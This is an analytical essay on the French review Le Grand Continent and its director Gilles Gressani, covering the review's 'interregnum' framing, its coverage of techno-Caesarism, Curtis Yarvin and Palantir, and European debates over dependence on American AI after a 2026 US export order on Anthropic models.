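# Gilles Gressani and Le Grand Continent on AI, technology and geopolitical power

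## The review, its director and the idea of an interregnum

Le Grand Continent is an online review of geopolitics, law and ideas, published since April 2019 by the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a Paris think tank. Gilles Gressani, Mathéo Malik and Pierre Ramond founded the think tank in 2017 while they were students at the École normale supérieure. Gressani directs the review and chairs the Groupe, and Malik is editor-in-chief. The review appears in French, German, Spanish, Italian and Polish, and the Groupe publishes many of its long interviews in English on a second site. Since 2022 the publisher Gallimard has also published a paper volume each year. The review treats artificial intelligence chiefly as a question of power: who holds the technology, who depends on whom for it, and what political order results.

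Gressani, a native Italian speaker, trained in philosophy and teaches political science at Sciences Po. His interest in technology predates the current AI boom. In a curriculum vitae, Gressani (2023) lists a thesis on gamification, two years supporting a research unit on "digital humanism" at the Collège des Bernardins in Paris, and a chapter in a 2021 book on digital emotions. He also lists seats in the twelve-member group that advised the French government on its 2022 presidency of the EU Council and in a Franco-German expert group on reforming the Union, so he takes part in the politics his review covers. *Le Grand Continent, ou la géopolitique mondaine des petits Machiavel*, a post on the blog letempsdessalauds, criticizes the review for this closeness to the powerful and argues that it produces a well-read geopolitics with no backbone. This criticism concerns whom the review invites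 and publishes, and does not settle whether its diagnosis of the present is right.

Le Grand Continent publishes short news items, long studies, interviews, archive texts and book reviews, as well as "pièces de doctrine", in which politicians and scholars set out a position at length. It also translates and annotates other people's manifestos, holds Tuesday debates at the École normale supérieure and runs an annual summit in the Aosta Valley. On its home page, the review describes itself as "conçue à partir de positionnements différents" (built from differing positions), with the aim of structuring a continental debate.

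### Reading an editorial line

By 2023 Gressani counted more than 1,300 contributors, whose views conflict too much for the review to share them all. The evidence for an editorial line is in what the editors write themselves: Gressani's signed articles, his questions to guests, the headlines and unsigned headnotes, and the presentations of the paper volumes. An outsider's essay shows only that the editors thought it worth printing, though a series of similar essays is stronger evidence of an editorial line than a single one.

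Interview questions are good evidence of the interviewer's views because they contain his premises. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques prints the opening of Gressani's December 2021 conversation with Jean-Claude Juncker, the former president of the European Commission. Gressani began by suggesting that the American withdrawal from Kabul "seems to mark a turning point". Juncker replied that he had "not yet made a final analysis", so the idea of a turning point is Gressani's rather than Juncker's.

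Credits also need care, because sources credit the 2023 paper volume to different people. Gressani's curriculum vitae lists it among the books he directed, and a conference biography from the Delphi Forum calls it "his forthcoming book". One library record names the novelist and former political adviser Giuliano da Empoli as its editor (da Empoli (2023), in *Fractures de la guerre étendue*), while another names only the review. A notice of the Spanish edition, The Diplomat in Spain's *Fractures of war amplified* (2024), gives the author as Laurence Boone, a former French minister for Europe. It is therefore safest to attribute the volume's unsigned summary to the editors collectively. Online, link previews for essays by outside contributors often show the name of the staff member who posted them, so the byline on the article is the one to trust.

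### Gramsci's sentence and the review's use of it

An interregnum is literally the time between the death of one king and the rise of the next. The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci used the word more broadly in 1930, while in a fascist prison. The crisis, he wrote, lies in the fact that "the old is dying and the new cannot be born", and meanwhile "a great variety of morbid symptoms" appear. The popular version, in which monsters emerge from the half-light, is a loose paraphrase. Sanahuja (2025) points out in *Interregnum* that Gramsci never developed the image into a theory, and that the standard dictionary of his thought has no separate entry for it.

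Sanahuja, a Spanish scholar of international relations, defines an interregnum as a period without hegemony, meaning rule to which the governed largely consent. The old rulers have lost that consent and fall back on coercion, which cannot restore it. No rival has enough legitimacy to replace them, a point Sanahuja takes from Theophanidis's *Interregnum as a Legal and Political Concept* (2016). He adds that the causes must lie inside the old order and work over a long time, so an outside shock does not qualify. He treats the Covid-19 pandemic as a "crisis within a crisis" that exposed existing strains.

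The review took up the word "interregnum" in the spring of 2022, within weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Doctrine* page lists an essay of 24 March by Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, titled "Europe in the Interregnum". Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *In the Interregnum, an interview with Wolfgang Ischinger* (2022), Pierre Ramond's conversation with the German diplomat, followed in May. Two days before it appeared, the review held a day-long colloquium at the Sorbonne to launch its first paper volume, *Politiques de l'interrègne*. The programme, Le Grand Continent's *Après l'invasion de l'Ukraine, l'Europe dans l'interrègne* (2022), moves from geopolitical realignment to war economy and ecological planning, and ends with a session on how to think about war "dans l'interrègne".

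The editors use the word "interregnum" in the unsigned programme without defining it, but the sessions show what they meant. For them, "the old" is an international and economic order, whereas Gramsci was thinking of a ruling class and its authority, so the review's idea of an interregnum is broader and looser than his.

In September 2022, Gressani wrote about the Italian election in *Le Monde*, under a headline that presented Giorgia Meloni as "l'apparition d'une nouvelle formule politique" (the appearance of a new political formula) rather than the return of fascism. The headline in *La Repubblica* that year used the term "tecno-sovranismo" (techno-sovereignism). The newspapers may have written the headlines, but the headlines are consistent with Gressani's expectation that a time of transition will produce unfamiliar forms. Sanahuja relies more on the parallel with the 1930s, though he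 warns against overstating it.

### Extended war

In the second volume, the editors asked what happens at the heart of the interregnum and answered that it is war. Le Grand Continent's *Fractures de la guerre étendue*, subtitled "de l'Ukraine au métavers", came out on 25 May 2023. It holds thirteen contributions and an afterword by the philosopher Bruno Latour, who had died the year before. In its summary, the editors propose the name "guerre étendue", or extended war, for a phenomenon they call "occulte et structurant", hidden and structuring. The term covers rivalry that spreads from the battlefield into technology, the economy and information. They write that fronts have opened from the Donbas to the metaverse, the immersive virtual world that technology companies were then promoting.

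That summary contains two claims. The first is that states now fight through technology as well as with guns, which makes a network a weapon or a target. The second, bolder claim is that the infrastructures that run across the planet hold "un empire de données" (an empire of data) and "articulent un nouvel ordre" (articulate a new order), whose form nobody can yet make out. A network would then be part of the structure of whatever replaces the old order, and this second claim is why AI later becomes important to the review.

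The notice of the Spanish edition suggests how the mechanism works. Some countries impose sanctions while markets for raw materials, energy and technology still tie everyone together. A state that keeps buying from its rival gives that rival leverage, which increases the harder the product is to replace.

The concept resembles an older one, as the editors acknowledge when they write that the battlefield of "la guerre hors limites" has changed. That phrase is the French title of a 1999 book by two Chinese colonels, Qiao Liang and Wang Xiangsui, who had already extended war to finance, networks and the media. If trade, data and storytelling all count as war, very little is left to count as peace, and an export ban seems to differ from a missile strike only in degree. The summary gives no threshold for separating hard competition from hostilities. Latour stretched the idea further in *Is Europe's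 soil changing beneath our feet?* (2022), where he opened with the plague in *Oedipus Rex* and spoke of "this collection of wars".

The mention of the metaverse now dates the subtitle. The next volume, *Portrait d'un monde cassé* (Portrait of a broken world), followed in 2024, according to Normandie pour la Paix's speaker biography, *Gilles Gressani*. *L'Empire de l'ombre*, which da Empoli presented in spring 2025, is subtitled "Guerre et terre au temps de l'IA" (War and land in the age of AI). The 2026 volume is *L'ennemi qui nous désigne* (The enemy who singles us out). Between the 2023 and 2025 subtitles, AI replaced the metaverse, while war remained. The editors deserve credit for asking who controls the infrastructure before AI became the obvious example. But their framing fits the metaverse as well as it fits AI, so the review needs evidence from elsewhere to establish which technology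 matters.

### From the interregnum to AI

No single text lays out the whole argument that leads from Gramsci to AI. Assembled from the volumes and the essays around them, it runs as follows:

1. The old order no longer settles conflicts.
2. No successor commands general acceptance.
3. In that gap, control of technology helps decide what the successor will be.
4. AI is therefore a political question before it is a technical one.

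The invasion of Ukraine alone does not prove the opening claim, because the post-1945 order saw plenty of wars and Sanahuja still counts it as relatively effective. The better evidence is that the United States, the order's main guarantor, is abandoning it. The historian Ludovic Tournès makes this case in *La fin du récit atlantique est une chance historique* (2026), an essay the review published on 4 July. He calls the process the "grand estrangement", borrowing a term that historians have used for the slow separation of the eastern and western churches. He writes that American policy is now openly hostile to European integration, and he traces this hostility to an "originalist" turn in the story Americans tell about themselves, back to the founding decades around 1800. If he is right, the hostility does not depend on one president, and an election would not bring the old order back.

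The claim that there is no successor is harder to defend than it was in 2022. In *La fin de l'Occident est une chance pour l'Europe* (2026), published on 1 December, the former French economy minister Bruno Le Maire describes a photograph taken at Shenzhen on 18 November, in which Xi Jinping sits at the centre, between Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin. Le Maire writes that the picture "désigne le nouveau centre" ("points out the new centre"). Taken literally, this means that there is now a successor and the interregnum is over.

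Le Maire's own comparison is more cautious, likening Shenzhen to an atari in go, a move that threatens a capture without completing it. A photograph shows two leaders deferring on one day, whereas hegemony in Sanahuja's sense requires lasting consent from many states. Five days later the review published a speech against European resignation that Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, gave in Hamburg. Its title was *La partie est encore ouverte*, "the game is still open" (Draghi (2026)). Neither Le Maire nor Draghi speaks for the editors, but by printing both within a week the review treats the succession as unsettled, and on this evidence that seems right.

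Sanahuja's theory partly supports the review's view of technology. He argues that an order holds when material forces, which include technology, fit together with institutions and ideas. But the order of 1945 first needed a military victory, and then social compacts alongside the new mass-production industry. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that technology can help decide what replaces an old order. The 2026 essayists also give much weight to narrative. Le Maire starts from the claim that the world's narrative is now Chinese, and Tournès wants Europe to write a new one of its own. The editors could answer that AI increasingly produces and distributes narratives, so whoever controls AI also influences them. That may be true, but it would need separate proof.

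"Political before technical" is sound if it means that governments and voters, and not only engineers, must decide who may build, buy or switch off these systems. But the phrase should not mean that technical facts come second, because they determine how much power a model confers. These facts include how cheaply a rival can copy the model, how long a customer would need to replace it and whether its owners can control it at all. If copying turns out to be easy, owning the best model confers very little power, and the argument fails at its third step.

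### Whether any period would fit

The economic historian Adam Tooze has criticised what he calls "interregnum"-talk. Even Achcar (2024), who defends Gramsci against him in *A Critique of Adam Tooze's Take on Gramsci*, concedes that Gramsci's famous sentence about the interregnum is "much overquoted", and names President Macron as the latest prominent person to quote it. According to *Memes and monsters of the interregnum*, scholars passed over the sentence in the 1960s and 1970s, when they took up other parts of Gramsci's work, and it spread only after the financial crisis of 2008. Zygmunt Bauman opened an analysis with it, as a frame for the ills to come, while Slavoj Žižek ended with it, and both used it to support arguments they already held. Le Grand Continent, which put the word "interregnum" in the title of its first book, uses it as a frame, as Bauman did.

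The starting date also slides. Sanahuja has the crisis begin in 2008. Mark Leonard, who directs the European Council on Foreign Relations, saw "symptoms of a new interregnum" in the disorder of 2016, in Leonard (2016), in *Playing Defense in Europe*, and the review settled on the word in 2022. Leonard's advice was that the EU should survive long enough to help write the new rules. Ten years on, the review presents the end of the West as Europe's chance to become the author of its own history again. When very different events keep yielding the same counsel, it is fair to suspect that the counsel came first. (Gressani sat on the council of Leonard's organisation from 2021, so the resemblance may owe something to shared company.)

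Sanahuja's definition of an interregnum excludes some periods. He names the Cold War and the years of globalisation as times when material forces, institutions and ideas fitted together. The definition's weakness is that almost any single event can be made to fit a process that lasts for decades, so anyone who calls a period an interregnum ought to say in advance what would count against it.

One such observation would be governments that are not friendly to Beijing taking their disputes to Chinese-led bodies and obeying unfavourable rulings without being threatened. That would mean a successor order existed. Another would be Washington resuming its guarantees and states that had broken the old rules backing down, which would mean the old order had weakened but was not dying. The claim about technology would be less convincing if a country had a long and obvious lead in AI but gained neither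 obedience nor consent abroad from it. Another war or summit photograph would not test these claims, because people on both sides of the argument can explain either one.

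## Techno-Caesarism: technology leaders as contenders for political power

The review describes the heads of American technology companies, along with rival states, as competing to replace the old order. It calls the technology leaders' project "techno-Caesarism", meaning that they favour concentrated personal rule over liberal democracy. "Caesarism" is an older word for one-man rule that claims a mandate directly from the people. Gramsci used it for a strongman who steps in when opposing forces are deadlocked.

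By April 2025, Le Grand Continent's editors were using the new word "techno-Caesarists" without explaining it. In *Avant-première de l'Empire de l'ombre* (2025), the notice for a book launch, they asked "Sommes-nous déjà vaincus par les techno-césaristes ?" (Have the techno-Caesarists already beaten us?). Readers can easily confuse techno-Caesarism with oligarchy, lobbying or techno-feudalism, which are different problems with different remedies.

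Oligarchy is rule by a few, and a few technology billionaires could share influence while leaving courts and elections in place. The American blogger Curtis Yarvin favours monarchy instead. When Gressani and Malik (2025) asked him to explain his theory in *Curtis Yarvin*, he classed civil society, institutions and the professional class as "oligarchy". He said that only "monarchic energy", which comes from a single point, can be effective, and he gave Elon Musk, not Charles III, as his example of a living monarch.

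According to *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace* (2026), a report from the Dutch think tank Clingendael, a small network of American technology leaders has moved from lobbying the government to embedding itself inside it. That is a necessary step towards techno-Caesarism but does not prove it, because a company can also place its people in government only to win contracts.

The economist Cédric Durand uses an economic idea, techno-feudalism, to explain the same alliance between Trump and the technology companies. In *Le techno-féodalisme est un Léviathan de pacotille*, he treats it as a new stage in the rise of "techno-feudal lords". In the English version of his argument, published in New Left Review, the administration frees the most bullish part of capital from federal constraints without trying to unite the ruling classes. Techno-feudalism differs from techno-Caesarism in that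 feudal lords benefit from a weak central state, while a Caesar needs a strong one to command. Competition law might restrain Durand's lords, but it would do much less to restrain people who want to replace the government that enforces it.

### *L'Empire de l'ombre*

*L'Empire de l'ombre* (Da Empoli, 2025), the review's fourth paper volume, came out on 17 April 2025 with an afterword by the Chilean novelist Benjamín Labatut. Its contributors locate world hegemony in the digital infrastructure that Silicon Valley builds, and ask how AI, cryptocurrencies and new forms of the internet change power. The volume continues the 2023 volume's theme of an "empire of data", with more emphasis on the owners.

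The book's contributors include the Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu, but at its centre is a dossier of primary texts headed "Archives des élites techno-césaristes" (Archives of the techno-Caesarist elites). In *Sans autre forme de procès…*, Le Grand Continent's reply to a critic, the editors say they set the dossier apart from the rest of the book and introduced it as material to study in order to work out a response. They had also announced Yarvin's "Manifeste formaliste" for the volume.

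Da Empoli's presentation describes an irreversible change of era and a war started by the large platforms. He warns that AI will feed the "machine à chaos" of social networks until it threatens the foundations of liberal democracy. He defends humanism, European sovereignty and an "art de vivre" that lets people cultivate their individuality. This summary comes from letempsdessalauds, a hostile reader who doubts that fine phrases can stand up to Silicon Valley's oligarchs. The volume's own thesis supports that doubt. If power lies in data centres and networks, a way of life cannot counter it, and "sovereignty" helps only if somebody specifies which infrastructure Europe should control.

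There is also a gap between the thesis and the dossier. Infrastructure such as cloud computing gives its owner the same power over customers even if the owner is a committed democrat. To show that the owners are Caesarists as well as powerful, the editors need evidence of what the owners want, which they take from manifestos and interviews.

### The Yarvin interview

Yarvin spent more than three hours at the review's office in the Latin Quarter, and the interview ran in three parts from 5 April 2025. In their headnote, Gressani and Malik call his theories "absolument radicales" in several respects and describe him as the "intellectuel organique" of the Trumpist counter-revolution. Gramsci used that phrase for a thinker who comes out of a social group and gives it a common outlook. Gressani and Malik wanted to know how Yarvin explained his influence on the new administration, and why the counter-revolution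 was happening now.

He was evasive about his influence. He said truth does not spread through influence, and that his first readers had already noticed the same things themselves, though he did mention meeting J. D. Vance, the vice-president, several times. He spoke more openly about Trump. He said the United States becomes a monarchy in practice every 75 or 80 years, as it did under Washington, Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt. He described the "deep state" as Roosevelt's personal monarchy "sans le roi" (without the king). He attributed the timing to Covid-19, which he said began the terminal phase of the left.

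The most pointed early question is whether being Donald Trump is enough to make someone a monarch. Gressani and Malik also distance themselves through wording, as when they ask about "ce que vous considérez être un changement historique" (what you regard as a historic change). Otherwise they mostly invite Yarvin to go on. When he states as fact that the pandemic began when someone dropped a test tube in a Chinese laboratory, and then offers the name of a scientist, they ask him to elaborate but do not challenge the accusation. Nor do they challenge his claim that nobody could oppose Roosevelt, although the Supreme Court struck down parts of the New Deal and Congress refused to let Roosevelt enlarge the Court. These opening exchanges show clearly how Yarvin reasons, but they give little help to a reader who does not already know the counterarguments.

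### The Palantir commentary

A year later the review used a stricter method, the annotated document, on Palantir, the data-analysis company that Alex Karp runs and the investor Peter Thiel co-founded. On 18 April 2026 the company posted 22 theses on X that condense Karp's book *The Technological Republic*. Two days later Miranda and Gressani (2026) published *Le manifeste de Palantir pour la domination*, a complete translation with a comment under each thesis. Arnaud Miranda, a political theorist, wrote *Les Lumières sombres*, a book on American neo-reactionaries that Gallimard published in partnership with the review. Their rule is that "Pour réfuter Karp, il faut donc lire ce qu'il écrit" (to refute Karp, one must therefore read what he writes), and by reading Miranda and Gressani mean spelling out what he avoids saying.

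Miranda and Gressani place Karp in a "techno-Caesarist galaxy" but set him apart from its other members. Thiel has held since 2009 that freedom and democracy are no longer compatible, and Yarvin wants a chief executive who rules as a monarch. Karp keeps the language of the republic and proposes no open break with American institutions. He suggests universal national service, so that everyone shares the risk and cost of the next war. Miranda and Gressani accept that this position is more moderate than Yarvin's.

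They nevertheless warn readers not to trust this moderation. In their view Karp would turn the state into "une filiale de sa propre infrastructure digitale" (a subsidiary of its own digital infrastructure), which would leave sovereignty without its democratic content. They describe how this works in practice:

1. Palantir enters a public body through a small contract. During the pandemic it charged Britain's National Health Service one pound.
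2. It places its engineers inside the client agency.
3. It imposes its own proprietary structure on the agency's data.
4. The agency can then no longer leave, a situation known as vendor lock-in.

The best notes set Karp's claims beside facts about Palantir's business, which readers can check without sharing Miranda and Gressani's politics. Karp says that Silicon Valley's engineers have a duty to defend the nation, and Miranda and Gressani point out that public contracts bring in more than half of Palantir's revenue. Where he argues that Germany and Japan should rearm, they mention the company's offices in Frankfurt and Tokyo and a 2024 partnership with the German army. Where he complains that public figures suffer ruthless exposure of their private lives, they describe ImmigrationOS, a Palantir system that combines passport files, tax data, number-plate readings and phone data on people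 facing deportation. They conclude that Karp wants opacity for the rulers and transparency for the ruled.

The weaker notes rely on an idea that Miranda and Gressani borrow from the philosopher Leo Strauss, that a text can have a public meaning and a concealed one. They argue that Karp's democratic vocabulary belongs only to the public meaning. But if his radical statements reveal his aims and his moderate ones conceal them, nothing he writes could count in his favour. The eleventh thesis, for example, is that society is too eager for its enemies' downfall, and that victory is a moment to pause and not to rejoice. Miranda and Gressani read this as reaffirming the absolute necessity of conflict, which is close to the opposite of its plain meaning, and one of their notes begins "Appel au meurtre des ennemis" (call for the murder of enemies).

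The notes also wrongly call Vance the first Catholic vice-president, who was Joe Biden, and count Karp among the "PayPal mafia", though he never worked at PayPal. Neither mistake damages the argument about lock-in, but both give readers less reason to trust the commentary when it interprets hidden meanings.

### From what they write to what they do

A manifesto is good evidence of intention when its writers follow it against their own interests. Palantir is a poor test because it makes money by following its manifesto. Its business also predates the doctrine. In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture fund, backed Palantir in 2003, and Palantir's predictive-policing contract with New Orleans ran from 2012 to 2018, but Karp's book appeared only in 2025. Miranda and Gressani themselves write that the first thesis turns a business model into a moral obligation. On that reading, the doctrine justifies what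 Palantir was already doing and is less useful for predicting what it will do next.

Yarvin has long advocated a plan called RAGE, for "Retire All Government Employees", which Miranda and Gressani compare with DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency that Musk led in 2025. If DOGE had followed that plan, its cuts should have fallen on the whole civil service. But the political scientist Henry Farrell told Louis de Catheu, in an interview for the review that year, that DOGE mostly went after agencies that conservatives associate with the left, such as the aid agency USAID. He said it had a much harder time getting into the armed forces and the Department of Homeland Security, which he called notoriously inefficient. This looks more like an attack on political opponents than the application of a theory of the state. Farrell judged that Musk's attempt to remake the government in months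 ended in "miserable and abject failure".

Farrell's wider explanation starts with grievances and puts ideology second. The Biden administration left Musk out of a 2021 event on electric vehicles, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz complained that they could only meet second-level officials. Founders across the political range also dislike unions, and Farrell thinks their quarrel with "woke" politics was mainly about staff telling them how to run their companies. He argues that fear of a president who punishes his enemies, along with hope of a share in the deals, now holds the alliance together. He compares the chief executives who followed Trump around the Gulf to ducklings behind their mother, and the White House to the court of Louis XIV.

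Other observers describe the coalition similarly. In *L'avenir du technofascisme*, an interview about their book on "techno-fascists", Hadjadji and Tesquet (2026) find that designated enemies, rather than common principles, unite the reactionaries and the technologists. A researcher for the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne found the coalition more openly divided than ever, with some on the Christian right close to dreading Silicon Valley's projects. Yet it held together after Trump and Musk fell out in June 2025. If it had depended on shared doctrine, it should have been much more fragile.

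Farrell does not dismiss the ideas. He traces an old libertarian strand in Silicon Valley in which founders become something like "God Kings" of small communities that people may join or leave. These founders want to escape the state rather than take it over. He also identifies a small but influential group of "dark accelerationists", who want to rebuild the world around AI and regard this as incompatible with democracy. The term "techno-Caesarist" fits this group well, but is less apt for the many executives who, on his account, simply want to be near the president.

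The main disagreement is over whether technology leaders are contenders for power or courtiers. Farrell's best evidence that they are courtiers is their response when the administration cut funding for basic science, which Silicon Valley needs. Contenders for power would have fought the cuts. Many people in Silicon Valley were unhappy, and even Musk grumbled, but nobody organised any resistance. La Vie des idées (2026) makes a related point in its review of Miranda's book: Thiel is a financier, not a philosopher or a political representative. His influence comes from his money and his companies, so a close reading of his essays can show what he hopes for but not how much power he has.

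The editors still have a good answer in their account of lock-in. Unlike a courtier, who has to leave after losing favour, a company whose software manages an agency's files stays on under the next president. If Palantir works as Miranda and Gressani describe, it could gain lasting power over the state even if Karp believed everything he wrote in support of democracy. This is the most convincing part of the review's case, and it does not depend on the theory of Caesarism.

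The concept fits especially poorly when an AI company openly disputes the government's terms, as Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, has done with the US defence department. A company that refuses those terms is hardly helping to concentrate power in one man. But it too is unelected, and it decides for itself what an elected government may do with its product. The volume's thesis about infrastructure covers that kind of private power, while "techno-Caesarism" does not. An open dispute is also hard to reconcile with Farrell's finding that fear and the hope of deals kept companies quiet.

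### Does publishing these texts spread them?

The European Review of Books' notice of Miranda's book, *Les lumières sombres*, reports *Le Monde*'s warning that inviting Yarvin to a conference on democracy in the Bavarian Alps could help his ideas spread into European politics. The notice also says that these thinkers openly intend to destroy liberal democracy by converting elites. This makes *Le Monde*'s objection more serious for a review with close ties to Europe's decision-makers than for a mass-market paper. The reviewer still concludes that Trump and Vance have left Europeans no choice but to learn how to fight back.

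Sylvain Bourmeau, who directs the online journal AOC, has been the strongest critic on this point. In May 2025 AOC asked whether the long interview with Yarvin really served to debunk the Covid conspiracy theory he was able to develop in it. It added that the review had given Thiel and Andreessen a platform "sans distance ni contextualisation" (without distance or context). On 30 January 2026 Bourmeau published a much longer attack. Its main accusation was that the review promotes the far right. The editors deny this, and their lawyers demanded corrections to 45 passages. Much of the dispute concerns individuals and is not evidence about the editorial line. The editors quote only the extracts from Bourmeau that they chose to rebut.

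In its reply, Le Grand Continent argues that he reverses cause and effect. The review says it studies bloggers and entrepreneurs because they are helping to redefine politics in the world's leading power. The editors write that it would be absurd to blame the review for a change of regime in Washington. They also say that they mark such texts clearly. Speeches and archive documents appear on sepia pages, apart from the "pièces de doctrine", and neo-reactionary authors get a distorted "glitch" effect. The editors add that their readers are adults who can judge for themselves.

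The editors are right that ignoring Yarvin would not reduce his influence in Washington, but the worry is about Europe, where a long interview in a respected review may well bring him new readers. The sepia pages do not resolve this worry either, because the Yarvin interview ran under "Entretiens", the review's general heading for interviews. His statement that "we needed a monarch" appeared directly under the headline, and several of his other lines were repeated as pull quotes. To put the interview in context, the editors organised a public debate on Covid conspiracy theories, whose speakers included the head of France's Covid-19 scientific council. But the debate took place on 13 May, more than five weeks later, and many readers of the interview will not have seen it. The Palantir format meets the objection much better, because the reply to each thesis is on the same page.

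Labels also fail if the author does not exist, as with "Jianwei Xun", a supposed philosopher invented with AI. His theory of "hypnocracy" held that power now works by putting people into a kind of trance. The editors reject Bourmeau's account of the affair. They say that they documented it fully, were the first to reveal in France what was behind the name, and held a critical public discussion with the sociologist Gisèle Sapiro and the philosopher Gloria Origgi. They do not say in their reply whether the 2025 volume carried a text under Xun's name, or whether the review had presented him as a real person before the disclosure.

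## Vassalage and sovereignty: what Europe should do about dependence on American AI

A company that European agencies cannot do without has power over them, and if the company is American, the American government can also use that power. The review calls the danger "vassalisation", a state's slide into dependence on a stronger power. A medieval vassal kept his land and title but owed his lord service in return for protection. The word suits a country that stays formally independent while another government decides what it may do.

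The essayist David Djaïz credits the phrase "vassalisation heureuse" (happy vassalisation) to Sergio Mattarella, the president of Italy. In a February debate, transcribed as Le Nouvel Esprit Public's *Dépendance européenne et française aux États-Unis* (2026), Djaïz explained that Western Europe could be happy as a vassal because, after the war, it grew fast and built welfare states while leaving the cost of its security and of innovation to the United States. Jean-Louis Bourlanges objected that Europe had not chosen this, because in 1945 Germany was disarmed, Britain was exhausted and the Soviet army was close by.

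The review still writes of "vassalisation" but has changed the adjective. On 8 June 2026, in *Une prophétie contre la « vassalisation lugubre »*, Gressani (2026) interviewed Éric Lombard, a former French economy minister who had imagined a Europe of 2050 that is divided, poorer and still buying increasingly expensive digital services from America. Gressani asked why anyone should take an interest in this "scénario lugubre" (gloomy scenario), and Lombard replied that without independence Europe was doomed to "cette vassalisation lugubre". In September the review put "vassalisation brutale" under the title of an essay, and in October it put "vassalisation cognitive" in a headline. These later texts look for a way out of vassalage without first arguing that it is a problem, as they would have to for someone who is happy as a vassal.

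A country can depend on another without being its vassal. The security specialist Nicole Gnesotto told Le Nouvel Esprit Public that interdependence is the ABC of European integration, and that alliances are a promise of shared security. One way to distinguish dependence, interdependence and vassalage is to ask how much a break would hurt each side, and whether the weaker side changes its behaviour to avoid one. In a dependent relationship, a break would hurt one side far more, while in an interdependent one it would hurt both enough to make them careful. Dependence becomes vassalage when the weaker side obeys to avoid a break, perhaps before anybody has given an order.

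### The restrictions of 12 June 2026

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June to bar all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied both inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Officials feared that users could get around Fable's safeguards and reach the hacking abilities of Mythos, the model underneath.

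The Commerce Department issued the order as an export control. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. Kahn's Fortune article *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that the company's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

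On 26 June the department restored access to Mythos for a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. The conditions, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, were that Anthropic would look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, kept the right to reimpose the controls. Some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch". The EU had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

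The legal scholar Anu Bradford opens her September essay for the review, *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (2026), with this episode. She writes that Europe lost one of the world's most powerful AIs overnight, when many of its companies were already starting to rely on it. That is true, but Americans lost the models the same evening. Few firms can have built much on Fable, since Anthropic had released it to the public only on 9 June, according to its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Europeans were worse off than Americans only from 26 June until the end of the month, and only because selected American organisations had access to Mythos.

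The legal precedent matters more than the damage. In three advisory opinions since 2009, the Commerce Department had told companies that using software through the cloud does not count as an export. But in June it treated remote access to an AI model as an export. The law firm Mayer Brown warns that the same reasoning could apply to many AI services sold to foreigners. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada is challenging the department's position in court.

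The episode is a clear case of dependence. There was some interdependence, because Anthropic had just filed for a stock-market listing and needed to keep its customers, but Anthropic did not make the decision. The relationship was not yet vassalage, since Washington asked Europe for nothing in return, but it would become so if European governments started writing their laws with the next letter in mind.

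### Choosing what to control

Bradford proposes that Europe pursue "selective technological sovereignty", seeking control over chosen technologies rather than all of them. She considers total sovereignty an illusion but also rejects resignation to vassalage. Her premise is that the United States is no longer a reliable ally.

Earlier in the year, in the *Politique étrangère* article *Comment la technologie redessine l’ordre mondial*, Bradford (2026) had stressed the power that states already have. She argued that technology companies can resist regulation but must eventually comply or leave. Sam Altman hinted that OpenAI might not offer its products in the EU, then took it back within days. She concluded that OpenAI's sovereignty amounts to the freedom to stay out of a market. The June order exposed a gap in this argument, because European law can keep a product out but cannot make a foreign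 supplier deliver one. This time, the supplier's government chose to withdraw.

Bradford also warned there that the constant pursuit of technological sovereignty leaves less room for cooperation and raises the risk of conflict. Selective sovereignty is a sensible response, since a shorter list of technologies provokes fewer trading partners. Both the cost and the effect it would have had on 12 June depend on what is on the list. It would have changed everything that day if the list included frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and very little otherwise. Choosing the list is the weakest step, because every industry will claim to be strategic and the technology Europe most wanted in June is among the most expensive to copy.

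France made one such choice in the spring or summer of 2026. Maddyness, a news site for start-ups, reports that the country's domestic intelligence agency will replace Palantir's software with software from ChapsVision, a French company. The prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said that France must not depend on the goodwill of partners who can turn off access to critical AI. The decision shows that a determined customer can escape the kind of lock-in that Miranda and Gressani describe, at least when a domestic company makes a substitute.

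Lombard gave Gressani a rule for buying weapons that could help with this choice. He complained that Europe's American F-35 fighters can fly only with Washington's agreement. Where Europe has to buy American, he said, it should secure "pleine liberté d'usage" (full freedom of use), and otherwise it should pay to make the equipment itself. For an AI model, full freedom of use would mean a copy on European servers that nobody abroad can recall. The June order covered transfers of Fable and Mythos as well as remote access to them, so Europe could not get such a copy of either model. That leaves building a model or using one that anybody may copy.

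### Building a frontier laboratory

Opération Prométhée is a plan to make France a serious competitor in AI within three years, with a frontier laboratory of its own. Le Grand Continent published the plan on 8 July, less than four weeks after the American order, and its finances on 15 September. In *Le prix de l’indépendance à l’âge de l’IA*, Claret-Trentelivres, Doan, Roucher and colleagues (2026) put the cost at 620 billion euros over the three years. They expect the plan to bring strategic independence and the economic gains that go to whoever masters frontier models, and they call it "tout à fait réaliste" (entirely realistic). The July article had called for several hundred billion euros of private capital, from both French savings and foreign investors.

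The sum is roughly a fifth of France's annual output. Spread evenly, it comes to about 207 billion euros a year. Lombard told Gressani that some 300 billion euros of European savings flow into American growth every year, and called it absurd that Europeans finance their own vassalisation. Prométhée would need about two-thirds of that amount a year for France alone. Even so, France would spend far less than its competitors. Bradford cites an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would together put nearly 700 billion dollars into AI in 2026.

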